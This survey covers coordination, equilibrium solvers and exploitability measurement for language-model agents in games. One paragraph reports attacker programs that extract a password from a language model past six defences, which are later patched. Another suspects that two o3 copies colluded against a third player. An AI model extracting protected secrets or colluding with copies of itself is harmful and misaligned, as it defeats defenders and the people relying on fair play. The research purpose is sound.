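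Game theorists call joint stag payoff-dominant because both players earn more there than at joint hare. Joint hare is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to play either. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) explains that learning can end at the risk-dominant equilibrium because of what a player loses when the other deviates. Here, when the partner switches, a stag hunter loses 4 points and a hare hunter gains 1.

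The equilibrium with the higher return can also be the more fragile one. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a stag hunt in which a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does. The least cautious agents settled on both hunting stag, with team returns near 60, while the most cautious settled on both hunting hare, with team returns near 20. When the partner's behaviour was perturbed, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters kept most of theirs.

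### What a language model brings to the game

A small network that starts near random play would end at joint hare in the game above, but a language model starts with habits from human writing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured these habits in thirteen models without training any of them. Two copies of a model saw a payoff table and were told that the other player was the same model. Each then made one choice without communicating. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in stag hunts.

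With the payoffs above, a score of 0.8 would mean that both players choose stag about 92% of the time, well above the two-thirds threshold. This is only a rough guide because the benchmark used other payoffs. It suggests, but does not show, that training such a model against copies of itself would preserve joint stag, since neither player gains by being the only one to switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, models cooperated at first but stopped because defecting earned a higher payoff against the partners they met.

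The habits help less when the players have to do different things. In games where two copies score by choosing different actions, several open models scored below −0.5, probably because identical reasoning led both copies to the same choice. The models' habits also sometimes differ from people's. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained models on questions where players succeed by giving the same answer. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on questions first used in Amsterdam, but clearly worse on a set from Nottingham, where they favoured options in the middle. Asking for the most culturally relevant option closed the gap, but more reasoning did not help.

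Training can also erase human-like starting behavior if the penalty for drifting from it is missing or too weak, as happened in Diplomacy and Among Us. The starting point doesn't fully determine the outcome either, since two of eight Trust-and-Split runs with the same model and method ended in greedy play.

### Conventions and cross-play

In many games several equilibria are equally good, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. Each is a convention, useful only if the partner follows it too. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point with its own copy. An agent from a separate run may settle on any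 of the nine, so two such agents match about a ninth of the time and average 0.11 points. Choosing the tenth lever because it is the only one with a different value would score 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way.

Cross-play reveals this weakness by pairing agents from separate training runs. In a two-player game, the score for runs $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{XP}(i,j)=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)+J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)\big],$$

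where $\pi_i^1$ is the policy that run $i$ learned for the first seat and $J$ is the expected shared reward.

Hanabi is the standard test. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. A hint tells a partner which of its cards have a certain colour or number. Hints are costly, so good players agree to read extra meaning into them. Hu and colleagues trained twelve small networks with each of four methods. All four used SAD, a self-play method for Hanabi. Some networks also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, and some used a remedy called Other-Play. These are the average scores:

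| Training | With its own copy | With another run |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column does not show the problem. In one pair of SAD agents, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

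Other-Play renames the colours at random, separately for each player, in every training game. It looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\phi$ is a renaming that leaves the rules unchanged. An agent can't make red mean "play" if its partner may see red as blue. However, the designer has to know in advance what can be renamed. A convention that treats all colours alike also survives, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

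Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so good cross-play scores didn't make it a good partner for people.

Seeds are a better stand-in for separate teams of engineers who use the same algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and kept the 11 that learned to play well. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

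### Language models as unfamiliar partners

General-purpose language models seem to have a milder problem in Hanabi. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them and found that a mixed team reliably scored between what the weaker and stronger models scored with copies of themselves. Similar training text may give the models compatible habits. Their scores also had less room to fall, since the best models averaged only 15 to 18 points. The researchers also trained one model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on other models' games and on ratings of individual moves. Its Hanabi score rose by up to 156%, but that doesn't show that it became a better partner for strangers.

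Similar training text can also create false confidence. In the game Cat & Dog, from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. If Bob guesses and is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 on average, while showing the animal earns 5.

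Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that a lit bulb usually stands for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that it naturally meant the dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, mostly chose the safe option. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy made matters worse, as the share of trials in which it showed the animal fell from about 75% to 5%. It behaved as if copies shared a convention, although they didn't. None of these models was trained for the game.

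Newer models did much better when they could write and test a program instead of choosing each move. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a policy for unknown partners. An agent could test its program only with partners it had made itself. Each run began in a fresh workspace with a differently worded prompt. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, and the finished programs played without the model.

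One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players cook together. In a kitchen that requires players to form a convention during the game, self-play networks scored 194 with their own copies and −30 with partners from another run (cross-play). The best of three older methods meant to fix this scored 23 in cross-play. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with their own copies and 218 in cross-play. Programs from all four main models beat every older method in cross-play in all six kitchens, and programs by different models also worked together.

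The models may have already known the game, and that shared knowledge could make separate runs agree. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens. But GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, and its programs still beat the older methods. The programs also worked together in two newly designed kitchens.

The results also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, more capable models produced larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Greater capability can help a model find a robust strategy, but it can also help it find a more elaborate private one.

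### More partners during training

A learner with only one partner doesn't have to understand its own messages. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find the more valuable of two items on a grid and pick it up together. Each agent saw the value of one item and could send one of four symbols per step. Partners succeeded in 98.7% of games, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5%, because it had learned to send messages in one language and understand them in another.

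With three agents, success with a copy rose to 94.4%, although no agent had practised with itself. A measure of how often agents sent the same symbols in the same situation rose from 0.22 to 0.53. This is plausibly because each agent hears two partners without being told which one is speaking, so understanding them is easier if both use the same language. Each pair of agents has the third as a listener, which would move all three towards one language.

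Another group can settle on a different language. In the lever game, one population can agree on one of the nine best levers while a second population agrees on another. Hu and colleagues also trained populations on Hanabi, but this didn't produce high cross-play scores.

Varied partners help more if they differ in the ways that strangers will. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) build such partners in stages, again with small networks and no language model. They first train agents by self-play and group them by convention using their cross-play scores. They then train a second set of partners, each able to follow only some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both sets. It learns to try a better convention for a few steps and to switch to the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow. In a repeated stag hunt, this would mean trying stag a few times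 with a partner who catches hares.

These are the normalised scores in three games where some conventions pay more than others. The "best rival" is the best of seven other training methods in that test:

| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best rival | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
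| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing task | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

ConventionPlay had an advantage because the adaptable test partners came from the same sampling procedure as its training partners. It also did better than its rivals when paired with hand-written adaptable partners. The method depends on finding the main conventions first, which would be much harder in open conversation.

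A remedy that takes less compute is to freeze one partner, as with the silent crewmates in Among Us, where training did change a language model's weights. But when Sarkar and colleagues compared training methods, the teammate that seemed unfamiliar was the same frozen model present in training, so the comparison didn't test cooperation with a stranger. A single frozen partner also represents only one way to play.

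### Human play and written conventions as anchors

Hanabi players often agree on written conventions before a game. Chirra and colleagues gave some of their coding agents the beginner's level of one such set, the H-group conventions. They then tested the programs with bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows the H-group conventions. The first two rows below are small networks trained by self-play with a strong push towards randomness, and by off-belief learning, which limits what agents infer from each other's past moves:

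| Agent | Own copy | Another run | Human-trained bots | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1's program, with H-group text | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid network | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The networks in the first row have almost perfect cross-play scores but still play poorly with any partner not trained with the same method. Separate runs can converge on a way of playing that people don't use.

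The written conventions helped greatly with the bot that follows them. They made no clear difference with the human-trained bots, where Fable's programs scored slightly lower and GPT-6 Astra's slightly higher. A written convention is useful only if the partner has adopted it too. Hayler and colleagues also found written guidance useful in Cat & Dog, where general principles shared by both players led the models to choose the safe option and earn 5 points.

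The hybrid in the last row is a small network that trains by self-play with an added penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The second term grows when the network gives a low probability to the move the H-group program would make, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. This is close to the penalty that kept Diplomacy agents near human play, except that the anchor comes from a text instead of thousands of human games. The hybrid played nearly as well with copies of itself as the best networks did with theirs, and it was the better partner for both kinds of bot. Chirra and colleagues didn't test it with people.

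The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model could play the same role when the learner is a language model, though this is an inference from these smaller networks. The penalty can preserve a convention only if the starting model already has one, and in Cat & Dog two leading models started with opposite conventions for what a lit bulb means.

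## How are language models combined with equilibrium solvers?

An equilibrium solver computes an equilibrium from a complete description of a game, including every available action and the reward for each outcome. Solvers have produced superhuman poker players, but a negotiation has too many possible sentences to list. In some systems, a language model supplies part of the missing description by proposing strategies, and a solver computes how often to play each one. In others, the solver works on the full game, and its output guides or trains the model.

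### Growing a list of strategies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PSRO, which builds its list of strategies as it goes. Each round fills in a table of payoffs between all the policies found so far, computes an equilibrium mixture for that table, and adds a best response to the mixture. This is what happens in rock-paper-scissors if the list starts with rock and a win is worth 1 point:

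| Round | Policies so far | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

The second mixture contains no rock, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. Plain self-play takes the same first steps but then returns to rock, because it responds only to the latest policy. PSRO keeps rock and paper in its table when it adds scissors, so the solver can balance all three. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this game is a worst case because its only equilibrium uses every strategy, so PSRO has to find them all.

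With exact best responses, PSRO always stops in a finite game. The mixture is an equilibrium among the policies already on the list, so any policy that gains against it must be new. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them is always a best response, so the list can't grow forever. Once no policy gains against the mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game.

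The process may take many rounds to finish. Even three-card Kuhn poker has 64 deterministic policies for each player. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially in games with hidden information.

PSRO is no longer guaranteed to find an equilibrium when a language model searches for the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO stops at "always paper" if the model fails to think of scissors in the second round. When a search finds no better response, the searcher may have been too weak to find one. For large games, Bighashdel and colleagues describe the result of such a search as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

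### Policies written as programs

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search for new policies without changing the model's weights. The model writes each policy as a Python program, which people can read and which can play any number of games without calling the model again.

Each round begins with games between all the programs so far, and a solver computes the equilibrium mixture from the results. The prompt gives the model the rules, the format for its program, and either the source code of the programs in the mixture or a summary of how they play. The model's task is to write the program that earns the most against this mixture:

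$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\sigma}\big[u(\pi,\pi')\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the mixture and $u(\pi,\pi')$ is what program $\pi$ earns against program $\pi'$. Hennes and colleagues tried three ways of searching:

- **Single attempt.** The program joins the population as the model first wrote it.
- **Linear revision.** The system tests the program against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model sees the score and rewrites the program, up to ten times. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher.
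- **Evolutionary search.** A system called AlphaEvolve keeps several separate groups of programs. The model modifies the more promising ones, and their scores against the mixture determine which ones it develops further.

Linear revision stops as soon as a program breaks even against the equilibrium mixture. Even a copy of a program the mixture already uses would meet this standard, since all of those programs break even against it. Evolutionary search keeps looking for higher scores, so it should come closer to a true best response.

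An earlier system, LLM-PSRO (2025), also had a language model write best responses as code. According to Hennes and colleagues, it gave the model the full source code of the opposing programs, sampled several candidates and kept the best without revising any. Its tests covered only programs from its own populations, so they didn't measure how well those programs would play against programs from elsewhere.

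### Forty-three opponents

Hennes and colleagues first tested their method on rock-paper-scissors repeated for 1,000 rounds. Always choosing at random is safe but wins nothing from weak opponents. After 20 iterations of PSRO, the team played the final mixture against 43 hand-written bots from international programming competitions. Some bots repeat a fixed sequence, while the strongest switch between many predictors.

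The table shows average winnings per match, the loss to the most damaging bot, and an overall score, which is the first figure minus the second:

| Method | Average winnings | Worst-case loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, with summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Linear revision, with code of the top five programs | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Linear revision, with summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
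| Single attempt, with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Single attempt, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Evolutionary search had the smallest worst-case loss, but linear revision scored much better overall because it won more from weak bots. Limiting the worst-case loss conflicts with exploiting weak opponents. For example, always playing paper wins points from a bot that favours rock, but an opponent that expects paper can win every round.

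PSRO favours programs that avoid heavy losses here. As weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, beating them no longer raises a new program's score, so a thorough search selects for programs that can compete with the strongest ones. Linear revision stops earlier, so its programs probably retain more of the model's existing knowledge of how to beat predictable players. The fifth row supports this explanation. Without any information about its opponents, the model still wrote programs with high average winnings, but they lost heavily to at least one bot.

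The comparison between the first two rows isn't entirely fair, because the model saw summaries in one and source code in the other. When both methods used summaries, the worst-case losses were 25.2 and 31.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. Linear revision was also sensitive to its prompt. Its overall score ranged from −125.8 to 122.1 across six ways of presenting the opponents, and the second row shows the version that did best on these same bots.

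The neural version of PSRO is a weak baseline because a player choosing at random would have done far better. An older method that minimises regret separately for different recent histories averaged 164.8 points with a worst-case loss of 16.3. It beats evolutionary search and linear revision on both measures.

The worst-case losses in the table are only lower bounds on exploitability, because the 43 bots don't cover all possible opponents. For example, the program with the highest average, 238.3 points, would have finished between second and third place in the original competition. It runs 32 predictors at once and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight. An opponent running a copy of this program could predict nearly every move except its random tie-breaks, but none of the bots was built to do that.

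### Poker against three opponents

The second test was Leduc poker, in matches of 100 hands. One opponent always called and another folded whenever it could. The third played a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR).

| Method | Average winnings | Worst-case loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 49.3 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
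| Linear revision | 43.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| Single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 | −45.0 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

Here a stronger search improved both average and worst-case results. The programs from evolutionary search won 110.3 points per match against the player who always called, while CFR+, which doesn't adapt to its opponent, won 62.1.

The best single program shows how a program can adapt. It keeps a record of how often the opponent folds and uses this to estimate the value of a raise. Suppose the pot holds 6 chips, a raise costs 4, and the program's hand would win a showdown 20% of the time. If $f$ is the chance that the opponent folds, and there is no further betting, the raise is worth

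$$6f+(1-f)\big(0.2\times10-0.8\times4\big)=6f-1.2(1-f).$$

This is −1.2 against an opponent who never folds, so the program stops bluffing. It is 5.28 against an opponent who folds 90% of the time, so the program bluffs constantly.

Every method's largest loss was to CFR+. The CFR+ policy doesn't adapt, so a loss of 4.4 points to it doesn't show how much an opponent could win by studying the program. Such an opponent could, for example, fold often to encourage bluffs and then start calling.

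### Collecting programs without a solver

Language models can also improve programs through competition without computing an equilibrium. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tried three versions of this in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, with a separate program or collection of programs for each side of the game.

The simplest version keeps one program per side and has a language model improve each in turn against the other. This resembles PSRO's best-response step, but with a single current opponent instead of a mixture, so the method may cycle. A second version ignores performance and collects programs that differ from those it already has. A third combines the two by adding a program if it is a new kind, and otherwise keeping the better of the new program and its closest existing match.

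Dharna and colleagues tested these methods on a chase between two vehicles and on a game in which an attacker tries to extract a password from a language model. In the chase, the first and third versions produced programs that surpassed strong human designs. In the password game, the attackers got past six increasingly strong defences, and the method could then patch the weaknesses it had found. A varied collection of programs helps a search escape dead ends, while PSRO's solver adds a way to determine how often to use each program.

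### Choosing what kind of message to send

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reduced each player's choice to a few kinds of message so that a solver could handle conversation. In a fruit-trading game, for example, the solver chooses a tone, such as "assertive" or "submissive", and a language model writes a message in that tone. In a scheduling game the solver chooses which day to propose, and in a debate it chooses whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion.

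The system builds a tree of possible conversations, branching at each choice of instruction and at the different replies the model might write. A second language model estimates each player's payoff at the end of each conversation. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) then computes how often to give each instruction at each point.

Gemp and colleagues compared two average gains over 200 generated games in each setting. The first is what a player gains by starting to follow the solver when neither player does. The second is what players gain by abandoning the solver's advice when both follow it:

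| Game | Gain from following the solver | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Following the solver was worth about four times as much as abandoning it. But the last column covers only switches to other instructions in the game, not other things a player might say, such as a lie about the value of its fruit that none of the available tones would produce. The message also doesn't always match the instruction. In a check of 100 debate messages, a language model recognised the intended style in 75.

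PSRO can extend the list of instructions. In the fruit game, Gemp and colleagues started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". The first equilibrium used "submissive" most. The system then sampled new instructions and added the one that earned the most against the current mixture. Repeating this added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic". A different approach, such as asking what the other player needs, can enter the game only if the system samples it.

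In later methods, the language model does more of the solver's work. *Game of Thoughts* (Hennes and colleagues, 2025) improves a language model's play over repeated rounds in which the model responds to earlier strategies. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts fictitious play to strategies written in ordinary language. In each round, a model summarises every player's past strategies, then writes a response to the summaries of the other players' strategies. In 13 games and negotiations, the resulting strategies did better than those from the comparison methods, including against opponents that adapted to them.

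A summary can misrepresent a mixture of strategies, however. If a seller opens at $100 half the time and at $20 the other half, a summary might describe a seller who opens at around $60. The best response to that seller could be wrong against both actual strategies. Fictitious play's convergence results depend on the exact mixture, so they don't apply when a summary replaces it.

### Solver regrets as rewards

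A solver can also grade a model's moves during training. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, did this for poker with Qwen2.5-7B. They first had the model imitate about 5,000 examples with moves from CFR+ and explanations written by another language model. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the solver's regrets. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the strategy the solver was using, added up over the solver's iterations. The reward compares the chosen action's regret with those of all available actions:

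$$R(a)=\frac{r(a)-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the regrets are 6 for raising, 3 for calling and −3 for folding. Subtracting the mean of 2 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 3.74 gives rewards of 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. This resembles the advantage in GRPO, but it compares the possible actions in one situation instead of several sampled outputs. Each action gets its own reward, so a good fold still earns a high reward even if the hand ends in a loss.

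The reward also gives the model no reason to mix actions, although poker equilibria generally require mixing. From the same regrets, standard CFR would raise two thirds of the time and call one third of the time, in proportion to the positive regrets, while a model that maximises the reward would always raise. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may preserve some randomness.

These are the model's net winnings in chips over 100 games. The last column averages its results against traditional algorithms and untrained language models:

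| Training | Kuhn poker, against CFR+ | Leduc poker, against CFR+ | Leduc poker, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −36.0 | −68.5 | −47.9 |
| Regret rewards only | −5.0 | −55.0 | −23.6 |
| Imitation, then self-play rewarded by results | −14.0 | −103.5 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then regret rewards | −2.0 | −34.0 | −9.8 |

After the same imitation stage, rewards based on regret worked better than rewards based on game results, especially in Leduc poker. The best version still lost to CFR+ in both games. Dai and colleagues found that its reasoning was more like an expert's but contained factual errors, such as about the strength of its hand.

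ToolPoker therefore trains the model to call a solver during play. The model lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc poker and 5 to a neural version of CFR in limit Texas hold'em. Most of this skill comes from the solver. The model has to call the solver correctly, follow its advice and explain the move. Occasional errors in those calls may explain the remaining losses.

### The game the solver has solved

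These projects find equilibria of different games. Dai and colleagues train a model to copy a solver that works on poker itself, and the model falls short because it copies the solver imperfectly. Hennes and colleagues' programs also play the real game, but the equilibrium covers only the programs that the language model has written. Gemp and colleagues reduce the game further by also using a language model to estimate the payoffs. In the last two projects, a better solver would reduce the error within the restricted game, but it couldn't add strategies that the game leaves out.

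A language model can also write the solver, and the result can then be checked on the whole game. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to rewrite parts of CFR and PSRO. They selected algorithms by their exact exploitability on four small games, then tested them on 14 more. The new version of CFR had lower exploitability than every human-designed algorithm it was compared with on 15 of the 18 games.

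Some of its complex parts helped mainly on the four training games. When the team removed those parts by hand, exploitability on the test games typically fell by about another quarter. One of its most useful parts was a simple rule that leaves the first 500 of 1,000 iterations, when play is still poor, out of the final average. The new algorithms have no proof of convergence, but exact exploitability measures how close each result is to equilibrium. Computing it was feasible only for games with fewer than 350,000 distinct decision situations.

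In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a model write methods for searching ahead, estimating positions and guessing hidden cards in many different games. The new search method reduced exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. But adding the method that guesses an opponent's cards from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. Such guesses can help against a predictable opponent, but a worst-case opponent can choose its actions to make them wrong.

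## How can exploitability be measured when actions are free text?

Researchers can't search every message that a perfect opponent might send, so they have to measure exploitability in other ways. From strongest to weakest, they can calculate the best response exactly, train an exploiter against the frozen model, test the model against a fixed pool of opponents, or report its win rates against other models. The methods are ranked by how thoroughly each one tests for a particular model's weaknesses, but the ranking doesn't always hold, since a badly trained exploiter can find fewer weaknesses than a well-chosen bot from a fixed pool.

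Researchers usually measure exploitability less rigorously in larger games, even when the games involve no language. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for training small networks to approach equilibrium. The paper reports exploitability in small games such as Leduc poker, but only head-to-head winnings in Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Exact calculation in small games

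In a small game, a program can work out the best response from the target's probability of taking each action in each situation. A language model that reasons before acting doesn't supply those probabilities directly, because many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same action. The tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated replies. Kuhn poker has 12 decision situations, so 400 replies for each, or 4,800 in all, would bring the standard error of every probability to 2.5 percentage points or less. A game with a million situations would need 400 million replies for the same precision.

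Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, applied this approach to an even smaller game, a version of matching pennies that the players play once. The models had no special training for it. These are the prizes in dollars in one version, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, Column plays Left an eighth of the time, and Column earns $15 on average. If Row always plays Top, Column can earn $20, a third more, by always playing Right. Qwen3.8 27B, playing as Row after reasoning, chose Top in 99.4% of its replies.

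Foster collected up to 40 replies to each wording of the game, used half of them to choose the opponent's best action, and scored that action on the other half. The split matters because a perfectly random player might choose Top in 12 of 20 replies, and an opponent fitted to and scored on those same replies would seem to have found a weakness.

The models then played again with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They could use it or ignore it. These are the opponent's gains as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game:

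| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | 95% interval with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 | 8.9 to 13.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 | 10.1 to 17.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 | −7.3 to 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 | −1.9 to 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 to 9.2 |

The tool helped only when a model used it. Haiku drew a number in nearly every decision. Gemma did so in 98% of decisions when the largest prize was small, but when that prize was larger, Gemma drew a number in only 7% of decisions and kept choosing Top.

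Average frequencies would have hidden much of this. In the version where both players should choose each action half the time, Gemma chose Top in exactly half of its replies as Row. But it always picked the action the prompt listed first, so an opponent who knew the order could predict every move.

Haiku's negative figure can't be its true exploitability, because an opponent can always earn at least the equilibrium payoff by playing its own equilibrium strategy. The fitted opponent learned from only five replies per wording and sometimes chose the wrong action. Foster also estimated how much an opponent could gain if it knew the exact probabilities. For Qwen with the tool, this estimate ranged from 0 to 9.5%, so its true exploitability could be higher than the 3.9% figure.

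### Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

In larger games, an exploiter learns by playing the frozen target. Let $u(\beta,\pi)$ be the average winnings of opponent $\beta$ against policy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, with each playing both seats equally often. Equilibrium play then earns zero, and for any opponent $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\max_{\beta'}u(\beta',\pi)\;\ge\;u(\beta,\pi).$$

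If an exploiter wins 0.2 points per game, exploitability is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An exploiter that wins nothing gives only a lower bound of zero, which holds for every policy.

How close the bound comes to the true value depends on the exploiter's budget, starting model and access to the target. Suppose a negotiating model concedes everything in response to one particular sentence, and an untrained exploiter produces that sentence on average once in 100,000 games. The sentence has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 training games. In a million games it would appear about ten times, which gives training something to reinforce. A starting model that produces the sentence once in 1,000 games would need only 10,000 games to produce it ten times. An exploiter with access to the target's probabilities might find the sentence without playing whole games.

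An exploitable model can look safe if the exploiter's training stops too early. The exploiter that Piche and colleagues trained against GPT-OSS-120B began to profit only after about 50 training steps.

### Exploiters in Liar's Poker and Diplomacy

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a small network called Solly to play Liar's Poker. In the main version, three players each hold three hidden digits from 1 to 3. They take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it isn't.

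The team trained a separate exploiter for each seat, for a million steps, against two frozen copies of Solly. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round, out of a possible 2. Against later versions, they won about 0.25. Solly may have had fewer weaknesses by then, or the remaining ones may have been harder to find.

Dewey and colleagues call their result a lower bound on exploitability. They tried an exploiter with layers four times as large, and it did no better. This suggests that the original network wasn't too small, but longer training or a different algorithm might still have found more exploitability.

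A single exploiter also can't show what two opponents could do together. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect that the copies' shared strategy let one of them infer the other's hand from its bids.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) uses an exploiter that needs no training of its own. It plays against six copies of a network that plays Diplomacy without messages. On each turn, the exploiter samples possible orders for itself and likely orders for the six copies, then plays the orders that lead to the best positions on average. Because it considers only a sample of orders and looks only one turn ahead, its results are again a lower bound on exploitability.

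The strongest exploiters took some of their candidate orders from the target's own policy and judged positions with the target's own value network. Their win rate was 48%, compared with an average of about 14% for seven equal players. A weaker exploiter used candidate orders from a network that imitates people, a value network from a separate training run, and only a few samples of the target's behaviour. Anthony and colleagues designed this exploiter to resemble a person who has seen the agent play only a few times.

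As training continued, the weaker of the two exploiters won less, but the strongest exploit hardly changed. Anyone who tested with only the weaker exploiter would have concluded that training was making the agents much safer.

### The Go programs

The best-known case of this kind came from Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they did not play Go well in general. They won by luring it into serious blunders, most famously by getting it to build a large ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. Human experts learned to use the same trick, which also worked on other strong Go programs.

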